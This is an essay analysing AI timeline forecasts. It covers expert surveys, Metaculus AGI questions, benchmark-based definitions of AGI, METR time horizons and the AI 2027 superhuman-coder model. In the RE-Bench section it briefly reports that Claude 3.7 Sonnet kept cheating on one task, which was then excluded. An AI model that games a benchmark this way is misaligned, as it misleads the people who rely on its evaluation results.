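No leading laboratory is known to have spent a year on Angry Birds, so the milestone may have been feasible for some time without anyone trying to reach it. Lack of effort doesn't explain the laundry result, because several robotics companies have tried hard to automate laundry.

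Respondents also got the order in which tasks would be automated wrong, even though Moravec's paradox was almost thirty years old by 2016. In 2023 they expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and AI to be able to prove theorems fit for top journals in 22. AI can now produce such proofs, though the milestone also requires it to think up the theorems. Electricians still wire houses by hand. In 2016 respondents expected truck driving to be automatable in 10 to 13 years, depending on where they had studied, and AI research in 80 to 124. The truck-driving estimate could turn out about right, since driverless trucks have carried freight on some Texas roads since 2025. The estimate for AI research looks far too long, given how much of the leading laboratories' code AI now writes.

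Alexander judged the 2016 survey more favorably when he scored it in mid-2023. He counted six milestones as early and six as late, called the accuracy "mind-boggling", and was especially struck that the experts had expected the history essay in exactly 2023. But he used a different summary of the answers from the one Grace and colleagues published. Theirs combines the answers to both ways of asking about probability and gives 2026 for the essay. By the published dates, at least nine of the eleven milestones he counted as achieved came early, so the balance he found depended on which dates he used.

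He was much harsher about the 2022 survey, and rightly. By his count, nine milestones came earlier than respondents expected and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, an AI called Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but respondents didn't expect a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached five more milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. The order in which respondents expected the milestones had almost no correlation with the order in which they came.

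Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as six years for something hard but not impossible, whatever year it is. If they did this consistently, every predicted date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas none would have moved if they had kept to their original dates. The median milestone moved three years later, halfway between the two.

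Experts have continued to underestimate progress in programming. In a later panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a difficult coding test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

### Whether the parts fit the whole

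In 2016, the researchers in these surveys expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, but they expected machines that could do every task to take 45 years. They evidently thought that the list left out a good deal, or that the parts would be hard to combine. They were more careful than Simon or Minsky had been, in that they did not make the decompositional argument.

The date by which AI can do every task should be no earlier than the date for any single task. In 2016, respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 2059 and to do every task in 2061, which is consistent but leaves only two years for everything else that could cause delay. The 2061 date is inconsistent with the forecast for automating AI research, which even the most optimistic region put in 2096. In 2023, respondents expected AI to solve the famous unsolved problem in 2050, three years after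 they expected it to do every task. Different people answered the different questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. The answers are uncertain enough that a three-year discrepancy is small, but the 35-year discrepancy in the 2016 survey is still large.

The date for automating all occupations, 2138, fits the parts much better because it comes after nearly every estimate for the jobs and milestones on the list. But it now looks less accurate than the survey's date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put general AI in the 2030s, much closer to the date for tasks. The occupations date was consistent with a belief that AI research would take about a century to automate, which was probably wrong, so decomposing a forecast can make its estimates more consistent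 without making them more accurate.

Respondents also don't seem to base their general forecasts on their forecasts for particular tasks when they revise them. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for the 32 milestones that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, though 11 of them moved later. The predicted date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and they apparently changed people's general impression of AI much more than their estimates for particular tasks.

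If forecasts of when general AI will arrive depended closely on forecasts for its component capabilities, people who disagree about general AI should also disagree about the next year's progress, and the results would soon show who was right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

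## Benchmark checklists as definitions of general AI

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers when general AI would arrive and, separately, when AI would reach particular milestones. A checklist uses such milestones to define general AI, which arrives when one system passes every test on a stated list. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still check whether a system has passed the tests.

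A checklist also makes forecasting look simple. The forecaster plots the best score on each test over time, extends each line to the pass mark, and takes the latest date. The coverage premise is true by definition, since nothing outside the list counts. The risk is instead that the proxy premise is false, because a system might pass every test and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

### Metaculus's two questions

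In January 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, put such a list to the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the rules. A single system has to do four things that the question describes as easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win silver in the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chat programs from people;
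- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

Developers may not simply join four specialised programs together. The system must be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. The rule is sensible because it tests whether separate abilities can be assembled into one system instead of assuming they can.

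Metaculus published a harder version in August 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who try hard to expose the machine. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, according to the copy of the rules in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. *Forecasting AGI insights from prediction markets* gives the other two tests. The system must average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each subject. It must also score 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt per problem.

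The median forecasts have moved a great deal:

| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
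| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The early swings partly reflect how few people were forecasting. The Decoder reports that the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747 by 2023. The fall of about 26 years in the general AI forecast between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain this way. The tests hadn't changed, so forecasters must have been badly surprised by what language models could do.

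Since then, the forecast date for weakly general AI has mostly moved later. It was about two years away in December 2024, October 2025 and mid-2026, even though AI improved greatly over that time. The 2023 median was January 2026, which passed without the question resolving. Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, and in Metaculus' latest figures, from November or later, the median for general AI was April 2030.

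### What AI has passed

In March 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick shared a tally of which criteria on the weaker list AI models had met, summarised in Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). According to the tally, GPT-3 met the Winograd criterion, GPT-4 the SAT criterion and GPT-4.5 the Turing test criterion, so only the Atari game remained.

These are three different models, and the question requires a single one. A 2026 model could presumably pass all three tests, but the question's detailed conditions are still a problem. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. The Loebner contest hasn't run since 2019, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), closed in March 2025 as "Ambiguous". Laboratories also have little reason to teach their best chatbot a 1984 video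 game under these exact conditions. The forecast for January 2026 was wrong under the question's rules, but that is weak evidence that AI fell short of what forecasters expected.

On the harder list, *Forecasting AGI insights from prediction markets* judged in early 2025 that robotics and APPS were furthest from being met. GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on MMLU, and later models have passed 90%. GPT-4 had scored 22% on APPS, but developers hadn't tested most of their newer models on it. A pass mark of 90% may also be out of reach if too many APPS problems contain errors. Robotics was probably the main obstacle, as it was for the laundry and LEGO tasks in the surveys.

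80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that this definition is both too strict and too loose. It requires robotic skill, which an AI doesn't need to do office work or help with research. But it doesn't require carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Ryan Carey made a similar complaint about the weaker list in April 2022, in the discussion under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, calling its four tasks "already almost solved".

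Forecasts of general AI can differ by years depending on how the question defines it. In early 2025, users of Manifold, a prediction market, gave about even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do any intellectual task a person can. Metaculus's median forecast at the time was mid-2030. Manifold's definition sets a higher intellectual standard but, unlike Metaculus's, doesn't require a robot.

### Ten domains and one score

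*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and used factor analysis to find which tests the same people tend to do well on. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises the results into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

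Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth ten points each. They divided each domain further, so that general knowledge, for example, gives two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A system with 100 points counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of what an evaluator tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
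| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a story or a user's corrections later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making them up | 4 | 4 |
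| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The list has a firmer basis than most. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of several definitions of AGI, notes that the domains come from a theory that the definition's proponents can't revise. A forecaster therefore can't quietly drop an inconvenient ability. The proponents still choose how to adapt the tests, how to weight the domains and what help to allow. For instance, evaluators have to decide whether an AI that writes notes to itself has long-term memory, and that decision could change its score by up to ten points.

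According to the same critique, it is an open question whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine as in a person. Another problem is that factor analysis can detect only abilities on which people differ. If nearly everyone can do something, such as notice that they have spent an hour repeating the same failed steps, test scores won't reveal it as a separate ability, and MYCIN's raters missed such abilities too.

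Adding up the points also hides gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can look high for a system with a catastrophic deficit. A person who could form no new memories but did everything else perfectly would score 90, though few employers would find them 90% as useful as someone who could. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's total would be 0 instead of 57. That seems too low for a system so many people find useful, but choosing between the two methods requires a judgment about how much the abilities depend on one another, and the psychological theory doesn't settle that.

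Hendrycks and colleagues say that their total score measures human-level ability, not specialised economic know-how, and that it doesn't directly predict automation.

### From 57 points to a date

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) used the scores to make a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Adam Khoja had worked on the definition, and its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, contributed to the essay. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had estimated that AGI was about a decade away. Khoja and Hiscott replied that AI was already halfway to AGI and that the rest would "mostly require business-as-usual research and engineering".

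This is a decompositional argument in nearly its plainest form. In his essay with Hiscott, Khoja gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

A straight line gives almost the same answer. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose 30 points in 29 months. Another 38 points at that speed would take

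38 × 29/30 ≈ 37 months

which leads to September 2028.

The total doesn't show where the points came from, though. Of the 43 points GPT-5 lacked, 23 were in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, and it did no better than GPT-4 in any of those three domains. Perfect scores in the other seven would have raised its total only to 77. No system can reach 95 without at least half the points for memory storage, where both models scored zero.

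A memory score that has stayed at zero doesn't prove that progress is blocked. GPT-4 also scored 0 for reasoning, vision and hearing, and GPT-5 scored 7, 4 and 6. Khoja's forecast is therefore reasonable, but it rests on a judgement that memory will improve as those abilities did, and extrapolating from past scores adds little support. The forecast may also be hard to score, because the definition isn't a dataset that a program can run on each new model. Somebody will have to work through the tests by hand and decide the doubtful cases.

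### How well people forecast single benchmarks

A checklist forecast can be no better than the forecasts for its tests. Those forecasts have a decent record, and until recently the usual mistake was to underestimate progress.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a prize tournament of 111 forecasting questions about AI. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. They overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices.

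The forecasts weren't very accurate. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The average log score, which is higher when forecasts put more probability on what happens, was 0.70, against 2.17 for Metaculus's numerical questions as a whole. Surprisingly, forecasts made two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead. Prieto adds that some of the computing questions had little to do with AI, and that most questions fell due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon afterwards.

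The most famous miss came from a different contest, for which the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts in 2021. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%, a level they hadn't expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 67.5%.

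Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's review covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers and half of them expecting machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Score at the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
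| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs and requests from real software projects | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On Cybench, some forecasters ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected scores to climb quickly to saturation, as usual, but scores stopped short of it. Epoch AI finds this puzzling because 87% of the problems had each been solved by at least one model.

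These forecasters chose to answer a survey advertised to people who follow AI closely, so their success doesn't mean that forecasters in general have improved. It does suggest that extending the trend on a benchmark works for forecasts one year ahead, but Khoja's forecast covers three to five years and abilities with no trend to extend.

### Whether good scores add up

Benchmarks tend to leave out the same kinds of work. A good test question is short, comes with everything needed to answer it, and has an answer that a program can check. Much ordinary work has none of these features. Epoch AI observes that even RE-Bench, which imitates AI research, has "clean" tasks with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real researchers deal with millions of lines of code. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* identifies long, ill-defined, hard-to-verify work as what might keep AI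 a mere tool.

*Hurtling through 2026*, an August 2026 review of predictions about practical tasks, gives an everyday example. One of the easier predictions was that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, which meant finding a date, sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering the right amount of food and a cake on the right theme, all within a budget. The author writes that "it feels like every component is there", yet nobody seemed to be using AI this way. Perhaps AI could already do it and nobody had written about it. Two AI models the author consulted disagreed about whether it had happened.

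Defenders of benchmarks rightly reply that scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. A model that leads in programming usually does well in mathematics and computer use too. Epoch AI, which publishes an index combining dozens of benchmarks into a single number, suggests that one underlying capability may drive all the scores. If so, a checklist doesn't need to be complete, because whatever raises the listed scores will also raise the unlisted abilities, much as training on text improved both translation and programming.

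The correlation between scores is real, but it isn't enough to support the whole argument. Nearly all scores rise with a model's release date, and any two things that rise over time are correlated. Among schoolchildren, for example, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. A correlation also doesn't show how well a model does a task, so the model that is best at mathematics may also be the best at planning parties and still plan them badly.

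Hendrycks and colleagues' own figures provide a more direct test of whether abilities improve together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, mathematics rose by six points and reasoning by seven, while memory storage stayed at zero. Any general factor behind those gains did not improve memory storage. Two models are a small sample, and the same figures show gains in most domains. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect many untested abilities to improve along with the tested ones, but can't assume that any particular one will.

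Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize and has argued that general AI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much those scores show about progress toward general AI. This is why someone's forecast of next year's scores reveals little about when they expect general AI.

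### Scores and useful work

In early 2025, when the best model solved 72% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Success at fixing isolated bugs was evidently a poor predictor of how much AI would help experts with large, familiar programs. The trial was small and the tools are now much better, so it is weak evidence about programming in late 2026.

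The forecasters in Epoch AI's review were unusually optimistic about AI, but they still underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, nearly five times what it had been a year earlier. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

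Sales measure usefulness better than exam scores do, but companies also buy tools they are only trying out. The signals from 2026 are mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects two reports from October, one that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, and one about a study of AI coding agents. The study found that the agents increased the amount of code but not of finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

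That result may mean that the agents can do the job but companies have been slow to reorganise around them, as factories were slow to rearrange their machines when electric motors replaced steam. Or the need for review may mean that the agents still lack an ability the job requires, since people check code closely when they can't rely on its author to have understood what it was for. A benchmark can't easily distinguish these explanations, because it supplies the task, the test and the reviewer in advance.

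## Time horizons and the list of gaps in the AI 2027 forecast

When a benchmark leaves out much of a job, a forecaster can list the missing parts and estimate how long AI developers will need for each. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic did this in April 2025 as background research for AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes over programming in early 2027 and is far more capable than any person by the end of the year.

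*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the leading AI company would build a *superhuman coder*, not when it would build general AI. A superhuman coder is an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the agent as it has human research engineers. The agent can carry out any experiment, but it doesn't have to be good at choosing which ones to run. It matters for general AI because Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to make AI research several times faster.

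### How METR measures time horizons

Lifland and Jurkovic relied heavily on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed.
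2. An AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. GPT-5's success rate also varied among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

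Like most benchmark questions, the tasks are tidier than ordinary work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people METR hires have never seen the code, so their times are closer to a new freelancer's than to a regular maintainer's.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, down from 185 for 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, which cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

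*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, such as GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take people about a working week, and the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance of it being below about 40. Within weeks METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That figure was very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warned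 that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours until it had longer tasks, which it added in November.

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This is a small problem for a forecaster, because a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress at the current rate.

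*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line through the early doublings may not predict the later ones well.

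### Extending the trend

The simplest way to get a date from time horizons is to choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs and count the doublings. In early 2025 the best model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed about a month and a half of working time, or 240 hours. That is just under ten doublings:

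log2(240 ÷ 0.25) × 4.5 ≈ 45 months

which leads to the end of 2028. Lifland chose ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which takes 73 months and leads to 2031. He thought that an AI able to do six-month projects could probably automate large coding projects, but he raised the bar because METR's tasks are so much tidier than real ones. His 80% range for the requirement ran from one month to 1,200 years.

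Both forecasters' simulations still had a median of 2027 because the forecasters also assumed that the doublings might get faster and that AI would speed up its own development.

Lifland preferred a method that he and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps". It lists the abilities that METR's tasks leave out and estimates each one separately, rather than accounting for all of them with a single, very long time horizon.

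### RE-Bench and the seven gaps

The list starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as making a training program run faster. An expert's reference solution scores 1. The median person scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two of the seven problems, one because an AI could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it.

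They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could average. To predict when AI would reach that score, they fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. They assumed the curve would level off at about 2, and the fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They then used their own judgement to set the ranges for the simulation. Jurkovic's 80% range was August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's was September 2025 to the start of 2031.

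An AI that saturated RE-Bench would still have to cross seven gaps. The table gives the median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The last column combines the answers of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap | What AI can do after crossing it | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
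| Engineering complexity | The same in programs of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | The same without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | The same across several programs that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The same on AI companies' actual projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | The same with 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
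| Other gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 43 | 33 | 75 |

Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the months can be added together without overlapping. This design also addresses the assembly premise, because an AI that reaches the last milestone has by definition combined everything on the list.

The estimates are mostly guesses. For feedback loops, Lifland first estimated that AI would lose 1 to 18 months of progress on RE-Bench if it couldn't make many attempts and keep the best. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives much less feedback than that, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that could do huge projects would already have learned to cope with some of the difficulty. He had an AI model, o3-mini, combine the ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of 6.

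### Why the sum is not the forecast

Adding medians usually gives too low a total when delays can be much longer than savings. Suppose that two gaps are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. Each has a median of 3, so the medians add up to 6. But the nine possible combinations take

2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months

and the middle one is 10. If both gaps always ran short or long together, the only totals would be 2, 6 and 18, and the median would be 6 after all.

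Lifland and Jurkovic's estimates for the gaps are lopsided in the same way. Engineering complexity, for example, has a median of 3 months and an 80% range from half a month to 18 months. Adding Lifland's medians gives 43 months, but by a rough calculation the median of his total is about 50. The difference would be larger if the gaps were independent, but the forecast assumes a correlation of 0.7 between them.

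Their assumption that AI would speed up AI research pulls strongly the other way. They guessed that work on algorithms would go 5% to 60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI saturated RE-Bench. When the superhuman coder arrived, it would go 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's view and 5.5 times in Jurkovic's. They counted algorithms as half of all progress and computing power, which AI would not speed up, as the other half. In Lifland's version, overall progress therefore ends up at

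(8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 ≈ 4.8

times the 2024 pace. If the pace climbs steadily to that level as AI crosses the gaps, 43 months of progress takes only about 22 months. Jurkovic's 33 months takes about 19.

This is a demanding form of the extension premise, because it requires AI to cross the later gaps quickly as a result of having crossed the earlier ones. A computational physicist who examined the forecast's code found that removing the speed-ups made Lifland's median four years later.

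| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After allowing for everything else | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In the AI 2027 models, 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but it was nobody's final median. Lifland's final 80% range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so almost any outcome would be compatible with it.

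### An entry for whatever the list leaves out

Forecasters before Lifland and Jurkovic seldom put a number on what their lists omitted. Here the omissions are counted as "other gaps", which make up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Estimating them is an improvement on claiming that the list is complete or ending it with "and so on".

It is hard to know how large to make the catch-all entry, since people tend to give such entries too little weight, as they did with the car-repair diagrams. Lifland and Jurkovic published no reasoning for their numbers, and FutureSearch's published reasons repeat, word for word, the ones it gave for feedback loops. A forecaster who thinks that AI research needs some ability nobody has named could reasonably write 5 months or 50.

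### Disagreements over the forecast

FutureSearch used the same list and got a date four years later than Lifland's. Its forecasters were slightly more optimistic about time horizons, but much more pessimistic about almost everything else, especially feedback loops. They noted that AI agents working on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. An agent that depends so much on a score may struggle when there isn't one. The forecasters also thought that real projects require remembering what dozens of colleagues want, even as the company's aims change. They worried that developers might have to generate a lot of new training material for complex programs.

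The physicist's main objection was to the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the doublings there could ever be take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite before 2029, whatever it was at the start. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The physicist also drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's eleven data points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never.

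Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought doublings would probably get easier at some point, because someone who can do a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a thousand-year one. This argument is plausible for very long tasks, but it gives little reason to expect doublings to get easier at 15 minutes. Lifland had by then revised the model so that the doublings could start to speed up later. He and Kokotajlo thought that without any speed-up, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still more than 10% likely.

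On RE-Bench, the physicist found that a curve fitted without an assumed ceiling levelled off almost immediately, at about the score AI had already reached. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasonably replied that such a low ceiling made no sense, because experts' solutions scored twice as high. But the physicist also noticed that the simulation never used the fitted curve, only the forecasters' own ranges. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, since they had included it before METR published its time horizons. They paid the physicist $500 for finding mistakes, but maintained that theirs was the least bad model available.

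Another objection is that new gaps appear once AI has crossed the listed ones. For example, while AI can't write a working program, nobody finds out whether it can tell which program is worth writing. Similarly, Lifland had written that progress on easily checked benchmarks kept surprising him, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected. The forecast's "other gaps" entry makes a single allowance for unlisted gaps, with a size fixed in advance, but doesn't allow for new gaps being discovered one after another. But a critic can always name one more gap, so the objection needs a test of whether the remaining ones matter. The best test is how much faster people get their work done with AI, because an unlisted gap slows them down just as much as a listed one.

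### From 2028 to 2032 and back

| Forecast made | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | December 2028 | – | – |
| May 2025 | March 2030 | – | Diminishing returns to research |
| December 2025 | Early 2032 | Late 2029 | New model |
| Early 2026 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | January 2030 | November 2027 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding |
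| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The rows cover three different targets. The first two give the benchmarks-and-gaps median for a superhuman coder. The next three are for an *automated coder*, which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The November forecast is for a harder target, AI that replaces the researchers as well.

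The December 2025 model replaced the sum of gaps with an estimate, based on METR's time horizons, of how much effective compute an automated coder would need. Its date was about three years later than the one from Lifland's original gap list. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed about half of that delay. The time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he required from three years to one. At his new doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

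Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's first predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI earning $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
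| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June | October |
| Growing computing power, including larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5 |
| AI speeds up research on algorithms | Behind |

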